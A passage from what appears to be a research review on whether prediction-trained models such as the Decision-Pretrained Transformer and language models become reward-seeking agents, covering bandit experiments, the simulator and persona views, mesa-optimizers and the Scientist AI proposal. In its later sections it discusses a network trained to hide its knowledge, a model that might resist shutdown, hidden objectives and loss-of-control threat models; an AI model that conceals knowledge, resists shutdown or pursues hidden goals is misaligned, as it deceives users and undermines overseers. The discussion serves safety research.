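
Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the causes of such failures in instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They prompted the models to maximise total reward. With ten arms and 50 pulls, the two larger models tried about 65% of the arms when they could reason in writing first, and the smallest tried 40%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. If the untried arms are no worse than the others on average, even the largest model with written reasoning never pulls the best arm in about a third of its runs.

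The smallest model also tended to copy. Given records in which one arm appeared repeatedly, it chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, regardless of that arm's reward. The largest model did so 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from supervised pretraining. This is plausible, because someone in a text who has pressed the blue button ten times will probably press it again, so copying can predict the text accurately and still be a poor strategy for getting reward. Self-delusion, in which a model treats its own choices as evidence, could produce much the same behavior.

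The largest model had a different problem. When Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's score and then act on the scores, it identified the right arm 87% of the time. But it chose the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried nearly three times as often as the right one. The model had evidently learned how to explore from text about bandit algorithms, without gaining much tendency to do so.

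The simplest remedy was to make the model try every arm once at the start. The largest model then played almost as well as UCB. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning added 12 percentage points to the share of arms the smallest model tried. A reward bonus for trying new arms during training raised that share further, from 50% to 70%.

Supervised training worked at least as well. After learning to predict UCB's choices in 32,000 recorded runs for each type of bandit, Gemma 2 had about the same regret as UCB, even when the records contained no written reasoning. Duan and colleagues' much smaller network had copied the Gittins index in the same way. A prediction objective can therefore make a language model explore if the data demonstrate exploration, which suggests that the earlier failures came more from the data than from the objective. These results don't show that ordinary text contains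 enough demonstrations of exploration, and Gemma 2 had already been instruction-tuned.

*When Greedy Wins* (2025) also compared the two kinds of fine-tuning. Both improved the models' play, and the gains from reinforcement learning carried over better to unfamiliar families of bandits. But the paper reports that the models developed a bias towards exploitation during training, so lower regret on a short test doesn't necessarily mean better exploration.

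*Failing to Explore* (2026) found similar weaknesses. Programs with simple rules for exploring and exploiting beat the language models on every task and with every number of tries tested. In one task, the goal was to find the highest point of an unknown landscape. The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often found a minor peak early and spent most of its remaining tries around it.

*Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that a model's prior associations with the options bias its exploration. A DPT has no such associations because its arms are only numbers. In preliminary tests, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 (instruction-tuned) and Qwen3 (which can reason before it answers) explored too little. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 did about as well as the 32-billion-parameter one, so size seems to help only up to a point.

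### Gathering evidence without reward

In a bandit task, every pull both earns reward and provides information, so it is hard to tell which one a player is seeking. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated the two with a task in which one of four buttons turned red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then named the biased button, which was the only answer that scored points.

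An ideal player succeeds in 67.8% of games. The researchers divided each player's shortfall from that rate into two parts. The sampling loss is the shortfall an ideal guesser would have with only that player's evidence. The inference loss is the additional shortfall from the player drawing the wrong conclusion from that evidence.

The 46 human participants won about 61% of their games, with a sampling loss of 1.5 percentage points and an inference loss of 5.8. Eight models trained for extended reasoning, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also tested. When allowed to reason at length, these models, unlike the humans, lost more through sampling (5.1 points) than through inference (2.9). Compared with brief reasoning, long reasoning reduced their inference loss by 10.9 points but their sampling loss by only 3.0. With brief reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost without regard to the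 evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest sampling loss of the models, at 2.8 points, which was not significantly different from that of humans.

Good sampling in this game would not prove that a model values information, though. With these odds, the most informative button is the available one most likely to be biased, and a system like the DPT, which picks whatever is most likely to be the correct answer, would press the same button. The game can reveal poor information gathering, but unlike the bandit with a revealing arm, it can't distinguish seeking information from guessing the answer.

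Guiomar and colleagues use "base" to mean models limited to a one-word reply, and most of these models were instruction-tuned. Two of them, the Centaur models, are also relevant to claim 4 because they are versions of Llama fine-tuned to predict human choices in behavioural experiments. They played near chance level, no better than comparable Llama models. This counts against the idea that learning to predict people's decisions is enough to make good ones, although the one-word limit also left the models no room to reason.

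### Does the reward change what the model does?

The DPT depends heavily on the rewards in its context. When an attacker falsified them on 40% of pulls, the DPT's regret rose about fivefold. Two groups have asked whether language models depend similarly on reward, and their answers conflict.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, argue that reinforcement learning emerges in language models as they run. They tested GPT-4.1, a model trained further after pretraining, on a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from four given numbers using basic arithmetic. After each attempt, a second copy of GPT-4.1 gave each step a score from 0 to 3 for how likely it was to lead to 24. The next prompt contained all earlier attempts with their scores, along with an instruction that alternated between trying something different and improving on the best attempts so far.

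Within 50 attempts, the model solved 90% of the puzzles at least once, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts. It did much worse when the researchers left out the scores and only told it to vary its answers, so that instruction could explain only part of the gain. It also did worse when they set every score to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the prompt.

In another test, the model tried to write the abstracts of research papers published after its training data ended. Its versions moved closer to the real abstracts over 200 attempts, while other methods soon stopped improving. Since the model had not seen these abstracts in training, it must have used the scores to get closer to them.

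In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) changed the rewards in a model's record of past attempts but not the attempts themselves. Their main model was Qwen3.5-9B, also a tuned model, and the tasks were two sets of programming problems and a simulated science laboratory. The model improved when its prompt included its own earlier attempts. It improved almost as much when the researchers removed the rewards, randomized them, or reversed them so that the worst attempts had the best scores. A model guided by reward should have done worse with reversed rewards than with no record of past attempts.

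They then tested six tuned models, up to GPT-5-mini, on 60 programming problems with a fixed record of five attempts. In 147 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, the model wrote better programs with a record showing true rewards than with no record. True rewards also beat both random and reversed rewards in only 14 of these combinations. This probably understates the effect of reward, because ties counted as insensitivity to reward, and a model that solves a problem under every condition always ties.

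In a finer measurement, showing the model its worst earlier program without a score raised the rate at which it repeated that program exactly from 0.7% to 3.1%. Adding the true low score reduced the rate only to 2.5%. On a related measure based on the model's probabilities, the largest effect of a reward was about 14% of the effect of showing the program.

For the best program, the reward seems to matter more. Showing the program without a score raised the repeat rate from 1.1% to 1.8%, and adding its true high score raised the rate to 3.0%. Reversing that score lowered the rate to 1.6%. The model therefore responded to the rewards in the right direction, but moving the best program to the end of the record had a much larger effect, raising the rate to 13.2%.

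Several differences between the two studies might explain their different results. Song and colleagues used longer records and probably a larger model, since Kwon and colleagues tested no model known to have over 100 billion parameters. The tasks also differed, because a programmer can often see what is wrong with a program without knowing its score, but nobody could guess the content of an unseen abstract without a score. Different instructions are a less likely explanation, since Kwon and colleagues report the same weak effect when prompts told the model to explore or to reason about the rewards.

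Improvement over successive attempts is not enough to show that a model is pursuing reward. Qwen3.5-9B seems to have improved mainly by imitating its own earlier attempts. The DPT, by contrast, uses rewards to work out which action is right, so it would fail badly if they were reversed.

### Are the models' beliefs consistent?

An ideal DPT updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and some researchers have proposed that in-context learning in language models approximates Bayesian updating. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this with the martingale property, which requires that a model's predictions stay the same on average when it is given results sampled from its own predictions. Chen and colleagues later applied the property to variants of the DPT.

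In three experiments, Falck and colleagues found that language models violated this property, and that their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's would. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), the models included GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and their predictions drifted most on longer sequences. GPT-4 is a tuned model, but Llama 2 and Mistral 7B exist in both base and tuned versions, so the names alone aren't enough to tell whether the result applies to pure prediction.

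A later paper, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), defends the weaker claim in its title. A model could, for example, give the right answer when averaged over every possible order of the same observations, but a wrong answer for any particular order. That would support part of the Bayesian account, but it would be little help to a player in a bandit task, who sees the observations in only one order.

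These violations don't explain the exploration failures by themselves, because the DPT also fails tests of Bayesian consistency and still has low regret. Exploration depends more on keeping enough probability on options that the record hasn't ruled out, which GPT-4 with the plain prompt did not do.

### Signs of reward and planning inside the network

Some researchers have looked for reward signals inside language models. Temporal-difference learning, a standard family of reinforcement learning methods, updates its estimates using reward prediction errors, which are the differences between how promising a situation looks now and how promising it looked a moment ago. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports this kind of learning inside language models, and *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small set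 of neurons that encode reward prediction errors as a model works through a problem.

To find these neurons, the researchers stopped the model after each paragraph of its answer and had it finish the answer many times from that point. If 40% of the completions were correct before a paragraph and 80% after it, the error for that paragraph was +0.4. They then trained a probe to predict this number from the model's internal activity.

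A model could have a signal like this without having the goal of being right. People who notice a mistake often write something like "wait" or restart the calculation, so tracking whether an argument is going well would help a model that only predicts text. If a base model had the same neurons, that would suggest they come from prediction. To call the signal a goal, we would need evidence that the model chooses its words to raise it.

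Song and colleagues found a related pattern in Qwen3-32B, a tuned model. They studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that draw information from earlier text. In 29% of the heads they examined, attention to a past answer correlated with its reward, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Some heads attended more to good answers and others to bad ones. This shows that the model distinguishes them, but not how much the difference affects what it writes next. Kwon and colleagues' results on that question are discouraging.

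Some evidence of planning comes from models trained on prediction alone. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained small transformers on artificial tasks and measured how much information the computation before the first output word contained about later words. This information was mainly about the next few words when the task was to produce strings that follow a grammar, but it also included a good deal about distant steps when the task was to find a path. Training on prediction can therefore lead a model to compute information about later steps in advance when the data require it.

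*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) studied versions of Llama and Qwen as they generated random samples. The models' internal activity predicted nearby future words much better than distant ones. These predictions became more accurate as the models' own output accumulated in the context, as if the models started without a plan and gradually committed to one.

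But information about future words may be present for other reasons. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) asked why a model trained to predict the next word computes anything that doesn't help with that word, and they identified two reasons. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because later positions will use it, and training adjusts this earlier computation to reduce errors on later words. In circuit sharing, the model uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation that is useful at one position also runs at others where it isn't needed.

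They tested this on a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network represented even the squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, though less accurately than the others. The training signal for those squares came from pre-caching and circuit sharing. In small models trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised the average loss from 2.53 to 3.29, so the blocked models gave the correct next word about half as much probability (by geometric mean), though they still learned simple grammar.

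The same study examined the base version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, so it is one of the few sources here on a full-scale language model trained only to predict. If looking ahead were a form of planning, the features that mainly serve later positions should be the most useful for guessing words a few steps ahead. Rofin and colleagues found the opposite for words up to five steps ahead. They conclude that the look-ahead is due to overlap in what nearby words require, not to implicit planning. They tested only short distances in one small model, so the result doesn't rule out planning over a paragraph.

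Pre-caching partly resembles reinforcement learning, which gives earlier actions credit for later reward, because training gives an earlier computation credit for better predictions later in the text. This can teach a model to prepare for later text. But the training text is fixed, so the model gets no credit for an output that makes the following words easier to predict.

### How these tests differ from the DPT's

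Ordinary text isn't labelled with the best action. If a novel's hero keeps playing a losing slot machine, the correct prediction is that he plays it again. Greedy play by a language model may therefore be a good forecast of what people do, or of the behaviour the model infers the writer is describing. It is weak evidence about whether the model could play better, and Gemma 2's success after copying UCB shows that at least one model could.

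Text also contains few long records of actions with numerical rewards, whereas the DPT's bandit network was trained on 100,000 of them. A language model may fail at bandits because the format is unfamiliar, and such a failure would be weak evidence about settings that people often describe in words, such as trying several repairs on a car. Success would be ambiguous too, because textbooks and code explain UCB and Thompson sampling, and a model that explores may be following those explanations. To support the analogy with the DPT, the model would have to explore in a way that its training text did not demonstrate.

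A text predictor must also infer who is writing. The actions in the DPT's contexts give no information about the task beyond their results, but the actions in a text often reflect the author's skill and private knowledge. For a base model, a run of poor choices is evidence of a poor player, so the best prediction is more poor choices. The same model might explore well after a passage that introduces an expert. A single prompt therefore can't establish how a base model explores. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found large differences between prompts, which suggests that the same is true of tuned models.

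Later training complicates the comparison, because reinforcement learning may give a deployed model a tendency to explore that it didn't get from prediction, or may make it commit to one answer sooner than its base model would. In Guiomar and colleagues' game, the type of training accounted for 86% of the variation in success among 19 open models, while size alone accounted for 9%. But the models trained for reasoning could also write at length before choosing, while the least successful models had to answer in one word. We therefore can't tell how much the reasoning models gained from the extra training and how much from writing before they chose.

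## What follows for arguments about agency in pretrained models?

Experiments on language models have not settled whether prediction alone can lead to agency, so both sides rely heavily on general arguments. The DPT is relevant to only some of the premises of these arguments. The older arguments predate it and the newer ones rest on other evidence, so their proponents have not claimed the implications discussed here, which are inferences from Lee and colleagues' results.

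### The simulator view

*Simulators* distinguishes the simulator (the trained network) from simulacra (the characters and processes in the text it generates). The essay compares the network to the laws of physics. Animals obey those laws and have goals, but nobody thinks the laws have those goals. The argument for viewing language models the same way has roughly three premises.

1. Training scores each prediction against a recorded target and never scores what an output causes.
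2. The recorded text comes from people with incompatible goals who often pursue them badly, and parts of it, such as the year in a timestamp, are not attempts to achieve anything.
3. A predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to its own limits. The essay calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis.

The conclusion is that the network can generate agents but is not itself an agent. Shanahan and colleagues (2023), whom Marks and colleagues cite as a precursor, describe a similar relation as role-play. *Simulators* accepts that language models role-play but finds no evidence of an underlying agent playing the roles.

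The first premise is true of the DPT. The inverted-label argument supports the third, because the same training objective would produce a network that looks for the worst arm if the labels were inverted. But the second premise is false of the DPT, because all its labels serve one goal, which the labeller pursues perfectly.

Suppose instead that half of the five-armed bandits in the training set had best-arm labels and half had worst-arm labels, with nothing to distinguish the two groups. Once a record was long enough to identify the best and worst arms, the ideal predictor would give each a probability of 0.5. The running system would then earn an average of 1/2 per pull, the same as random play.

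Suppose each context also included an earlier answer from the same labeller. If that answer named an arm that was clearly the worst, the ideal predictor would then look for the worst arm. After a different answer, it would look for the best arm, using the same weights. This network would fit the simulator view well, because its goal would come from the context.

The real DPT has only one goal available, choosing the best arm, and that goal is in its weights. False rewards can mislead it about which arm is best, but no context gives it the goal of choosing the worst. According to *Simulators*, a language model differs from the usual picture of an agent because the network and the agent it generates are different things. In the DPT, the two are hard to separate.

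The essay leaves open whether a simulator would still differ from a reinforcement learning agent if all its training data came from an agent optimised for reward. The DPT suggests that the answer depends on what that agent knew. If the agent had to discover each task, as RL² does, an ideal predictor of its actions would reproduce its exploration, including any pulls it made to gain information. If the agent already knew each task, the predictor would perform Thompson sampling, which never pulls the revealing arm in the eleven-armed bandit.

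### What the no-feedback argument rules out

The first premise of the simulator view also supports the narrower no-feedback argument. If a model's training never scores consequences, there is no reason to expect the model to have preferences about them.

*Simulators* describes how an agent that valued accurate prediction might behave. It would, for example, try to make its future text easier to predict, and it would resist being shut down. The eleven-armed bandit allows a small test for the first behavior, because pulling the revealing arm makes every later label certain.

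If the program follows the ideal predictor's outputs instead, the expected penalties after the first prediction add up to about 7.9. Moving half of the first prediction's probability to the revealing arm would add ln 2, or about 0.69, to the first penalty, but would give a 50% chance of avoiding all the later ones. A system that optimized its accuracy over the whole run would make this change. The ideal DPT does not, because other programs chose the training contexts and training never rewarded the network for making its own next prediction easier.

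So the DPT supports the argument about preferences. But it refutes a stronger conclusion, easily drawn from the same premises, that a system built from such a network will not behave as if it were pursuing an outcome. In Dark Room, the running system crosses several unrewarded squares to get back to the goal. *Simulators* allows for this. It points out that predictive training scores each action directly, not by its results, but that predicting a goal-directed action well can still require taking the future into account.

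### Language models as models of agents

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains how training on contradictory text can still produce coherent characters. He argues that people write with particular beliefs and aims, and that a network can predict the rest of a document better if it infers these from the opening. Those inferences then shape the text it generates. He concludes that a language model can act like a particular agent in the right context, although the model as a whole is not an agent.

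Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both, including the contradictions. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles without author labels. A simple classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he started the network in the average state for type A articles, it generated type A statements 89% of the time.

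He also cites a network that other researchers trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. The activity of a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether film reviews were favourable, and setting that activity by hand changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

The DPT is further evidence that prediction can lead a network to infer something hidden and act on it. However, the DPT infers facts about the task, whereas language models infer facts about a writer. Andreas suggests that a belief is a part of a system's state closely related to its past observations, while a desire is a part independent of those observations but closely related to its actions. By that standard, the DPT's estimate of which arm is best resembles a belief, and its tendency to choose the best arm, which training fixed in advance, resembles a desire.

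A model must also treat its own outputs differently when writing in character than when acting in the world. Suppose the two sets of statements in the encyclopedia are equally large and do not overlap. If the network happens to begin an article with a statement from type A's set, type B is no longer possible, and the probability of type A is 2/3. After three such statements, it is 8/9.

When the network writes an article, its only evidence about the author is its own output. Updating on that output keeps the text coherent and does no harm, because the article has no author beyond what the text implies. In a bandit problem, the best arm doesn't depend on what the player does, so a player who treated its own choices as evidence about which arm is best would be fooling itself. A model could therefore be excellent at staying in character and still act badly on its own guesses.

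### Does the DPT refute the simulator view or confirm it?

On one reading, the DPT refutes the claim that predictive training cannot produce a policy that adapts to reward. It explored new bandits although its data contained no example of this to copy, and it earned about as much as Thompson sampling, which by any ordinary standard is a policy for earning reward. Calling the network a simulator describes how it acquired its policy but doesn't change what the policy does. The distinction between a simulator and its characters also explains little about a network with only one goal.

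On the other reading, the DPT simulates an expert whose task is unknown, and so confirms the simulator view. Each output is a forecast of the expert's answer, and the exploration comes only from uncertainty in that forecast. This view is compatible with the model outperforming the recorded players. *Simulators* argues that a predictor can learn whatever regularities the whole dataset reveals, which may allow better play than the best recorded run. It cites the Decision Transformer, which can produce strong play after training on random play.

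The simulator reading also explains behaviour that a desire for reward does not, such as the reversal under worst-arm labels and the neglect of the arm that always gives a reward of 0.9. The refutation reading can explain these cases only if we assign the policy a goal that nearly restates the labels.

The simulator reading also has a weakness. According to *Simulators*, the sequences that a good simulator generates should become statistically indistinguishable from its training data. The DPT's runs look quite different from the records it trained on, because the contexts and labels came from different sources. They also don't look like an expert's runs, since an expert who knew the task would pull the same arm every time. The DPT instead simulates the expert's next answer, given whatever record it has.

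In ordinary bandits, both readings predict the same pulls. They predict different behavior when an action is useful but has never been a label, such as pulling the revealing arm. A trained network rarely gives any action a probability of exactly zero, so a few such pulls would prove little. A better test would be to train the network on two versions of the eleven-armed bandit, with a symbol in the input to distinguish them. The extra arm's payoff would identify the best arm in one version and be a random number in the same range in the other. In both versions, the contexts would include pulls of the extra arm, but it would never be the label.

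If imperfect training leaves a 1% probability on the extra arm, the program will begin with that arm in about 10 of every 1,000 new bandits of each version. The simulator reading predicts roughly equal counts for the two versions. If the program instead began with the extra arm in 10 of 1,000 uninformative bandits and 300 of 1,000 informative ones, imperfect training would be a poor explanation. The network would seem to be choosing the arm for what it reveals, as claim 3 requires.

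The training penalty makes that result unlikely. But even equal numbers would not show that prediction cannot produce adaptive policies, because the results on ordinary bandits already refute that claim. On present evidence, the refutation reading is right about what predictive training can produce, and the simulator reading better explains why this network acts as it does.

### Personas and agency outside them

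Marks and colleagues extend the simulator view to chat assistants. They argue that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, that character's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

Part of the evidence for the persona account is that narrow training can have surprisingly broad effects. For example, a language model trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests may begin, in unrelated conversations, to express a desire to harm people. On this account, the training examples are evidence about the character, and somebody who slips security flaws into code may well be malicious. When the training prompts ask for insecure code, the broader change does not appear, because writing it no longer suggests malice.

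The DPT learned from no human text, so it has no bearing on whether assistants draw on human characters. It does bear on whether personas are the only possible source of agency. Marks and colleagues describe several positions on this:

- On the "operating system" view, the network is like a neutral simulation engine, and all the agency belongs to the characters.
- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network is an agent with its own alien goals and only plays the Assistant.
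- On the "router" view, the network has a simple mechanism for choosing among personas, which may serve a goal that none of the personas has.

To illustrate the router view, they imagine a network trained to appear ignorant of the 2024 Olympics. It could simulate a well-informed character until somebody mentions the Games, then switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. The system would be hiding what it knows, although neither character would be lying.

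An ideal DPT has a similar structure. Each expert it might be imitating would pull one arm for the entire run, so none of them explores. But a player that mixes their answers according to the evidence does explore, which someone studying the experts one at a time would miss. The DPT therefore gives a reason to doubt that a system can have only the behavioural tendencies of the characters it simulates.

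It is a limited reason, because the DPT's exploration comes from uncertainty about the label and serves no further goal. The router in the Olympics example also comes from training after the prediction stage, and the DPT had no such training.

Marks and colleagues also accept that agency can arise without personas. Reinforcement learning has taken networks from random weights to superhuman play at chess and Go, with no human games to copy. The DPT is a more modest example from supervised learning. It had no characters to draw on, but it learned a policy that adapts to reward. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the account, leaves open whether later training gives assistants goals beyond producing plausible text. It also raises the concern that longer and more intensive training of this kind could make assistants less like personas.

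### Hidden objectives

The mesa-optimizer argument of Hubinger and colleagues concerns objectives that nobody intended. When tasks vary a great deal, a network that searches for good outputs may do better than one that relies on fixed responses. Training selects networks for their outputs, and different internal objectives can produce the same outputs during training but different ones later. Training could therefore produce a network that pursues an objective other than the one it was trained on.

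None of these steps depends on reinforcement learning, so the argument could apply to predictors. *Simulators* lists as open questions why such optimizers would form in predictive training and how to test for them.

The DPT partly supports the step about varied tasks. No fixed answer would have worked across its training bandits, and training produced a general procedure for adapting to new ones. But nobody has shown that the procedure involves internal search. The DPT is also no evidence of a hidden objective. Chen and colleagues found that its probabilities differ from those of a posterior sampler, but such errors amount to an objective only if they consistently favour some outcome, and the researchers did not test for that.

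### Predictors designed to have no goals

Scientist AI, a design for a powerful predictor that would answer questions without having goals, is the proposal that depends most directly on these arguments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness, and that removing any one of these would therefore prevent most kinds of loss of control. Scientist AI removes goal-directedness and severely restricts the ability to act.

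Bengio and colleagues base their case for such a predictor on the two conditions described earlier: the effects of its predictions never feed back into training, and the data record most human text as something a person said. They call training that meets the first condition consequence-invariant. Any agency the system needs can go in separate code, called the scaffold, that people can audit.

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agentic scaffold that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely consequences, and another part of the system compares the estimates with safety thresholds before allowing the installation.

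The original DPT meets the informal condition on training, since its dataset was fixed and nobody scored the effects of its outputs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that a classifier trained with log likelihood is not goal-directed, and the DPT is such a classifier. Yet when a program carries out the DPT's answers, the system reliably finds the best arm.

The DPT doesn't contradict the Scientist AI proposal, which warns that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answers and adding the new observations to the next question. The DPT's online loop does almost the same thing. Its network is tiny and the program around it is very simple, so turning a predictor into an agent need not be difficult.

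Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance formally, using symmetry. If relabelling possible futures leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, an invariant predictor must give any event the same probability as its relabelled counterpart.

In one of their examples, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and any published probability of "right" between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true probability. A predictor could steer the number towards 5 by giving "right" a probability of 3/4 when the number is below 5 and 1/4 when it is above. But exchanging left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so an invariant predictor that favours "right" at 3 must favour "left" at −3, which leads away from 5. Such a predictor could still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

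The basic bandit has a comparable symmetry. Replacing every reward r with 1 − r leaves the distribution of tasks unchanged but exchanges the best and worst arms. An ideal predictor that could identify both the best arm and the worst arm would treat the two predictions symmetrically, favouring neither high nor low reward. The system would come to favour one of them when a program requested only one kind of prediction and acted on it.

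### Why rarity depends on the target

Bengio and colleagues respond to the mesa-optimizer argument by estimating how rare dangerous predictors are. They group predictors by total error. Let R be the largest share of any group that would be dangerous before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training could increase the dangerous share of any group. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the limit would be one in a billion.

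They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and 100 users are harmed only if the predictor misses the danger in 100 replies to each of them. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 mistakes would be 10^−20,000. The theorem does not assume independence. They acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate R or C in practice.

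The DPT shows how much this reasoning depends on the prediction target. Nearly all networks with a very low penalty on best-arm labels would pursue reward when a program ran their outputs, as long as their predictions stayed accurate on the records that their own play produced. They would make thousands of coordinated choices because a single rule, naming the best arm, determines them all.

The estimate of rarity therefore applies to departures from the target, but not to a target that already encodes a goal. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and assume a neutral prior and dataset. They also assume that an ideal predictor would be safe to use behind the system's safety checks.

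### What to predict and how to use it

Comparing two designs makes the practical lesson clearer. In the first, a network learns from recorded pulls to predict each arm's average reward, and a program then chooses which arm to pull. If the program always chooses the arm with the highest prediction, it may get stuck like the greedy player, so the designer has to add a rule for exploring. Anyone who reads the program can see that it seeks reward and how it explores.

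The DPT is the second design. Its program contains no goal, and its only exploration rule is to sample actions from the network's probabilities. Training the network on labels that give the worst arm would make the finished system avoid reward, with no change to the program.

Both designs can learn from fixed data with a penalty for inaccurate predictions, so inspecting the loss would not distinguish them. Someone who wants a predictor without goals also has to check what it predicts, where the targets came from and how its answers are used. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the related point that when a user asks for a plan of action, sampling a probable one may resemble reward maximisation even though training involved no reward.

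Predicting facts instead of actions makes the goal easier to find, but the whole system may still be an agent. The same paper proposes choosing experiments likely to reduce uncertainty about competing theories. In the eleven-armed bandit, a program with such a rule would favour the revealing arm, which an ideal DPT never pulls. So a system built around a non-agentic predictor could seek information more actively than the DPT does.

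### The defenders' reply

Defenders of non-agentic predictors can accept all of this. Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that their guarantees concern goals arising inside the predictor and do not prevent anyone from using it in an agentic system. They worry mainly about implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. The experimenters did specify the DPT's goal, by computing the best action for every example. The ideal predictor also neglects the revealing arm, as we would expect from the no-feedback argument.

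They can add that their design has protections the DPT lacks. The scaffold would withhold an answer if the predictor estimated that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much. Observations of what happened after a prediction could go into a new dataset for a later training run, but could not influence the current one.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the DPT refutes the proposal, but it is less reassuring about unforeseen behaviour. Lee and colleagues specified the best action in each task, but not exploration. Designers can know exactly what a network predicts and still be surprised by what happens when a program acts on the predictions.

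Human text also makes it harder to distinguish factual questions from requests for decisions. "What would an experienced engineer do next?" is a factual question about a person. Storing the training text as a record of what engineers said or did may keep the predictor from adopting their goals. But if a program carries out the answer, the system still does roughly what the engineer would have done, for whatever purpose the engineer had. Preventing harm then depends on the scaffold and its safety checks, and Bengio and colleagues exclude the safety of agentic scaffolds from their argument.
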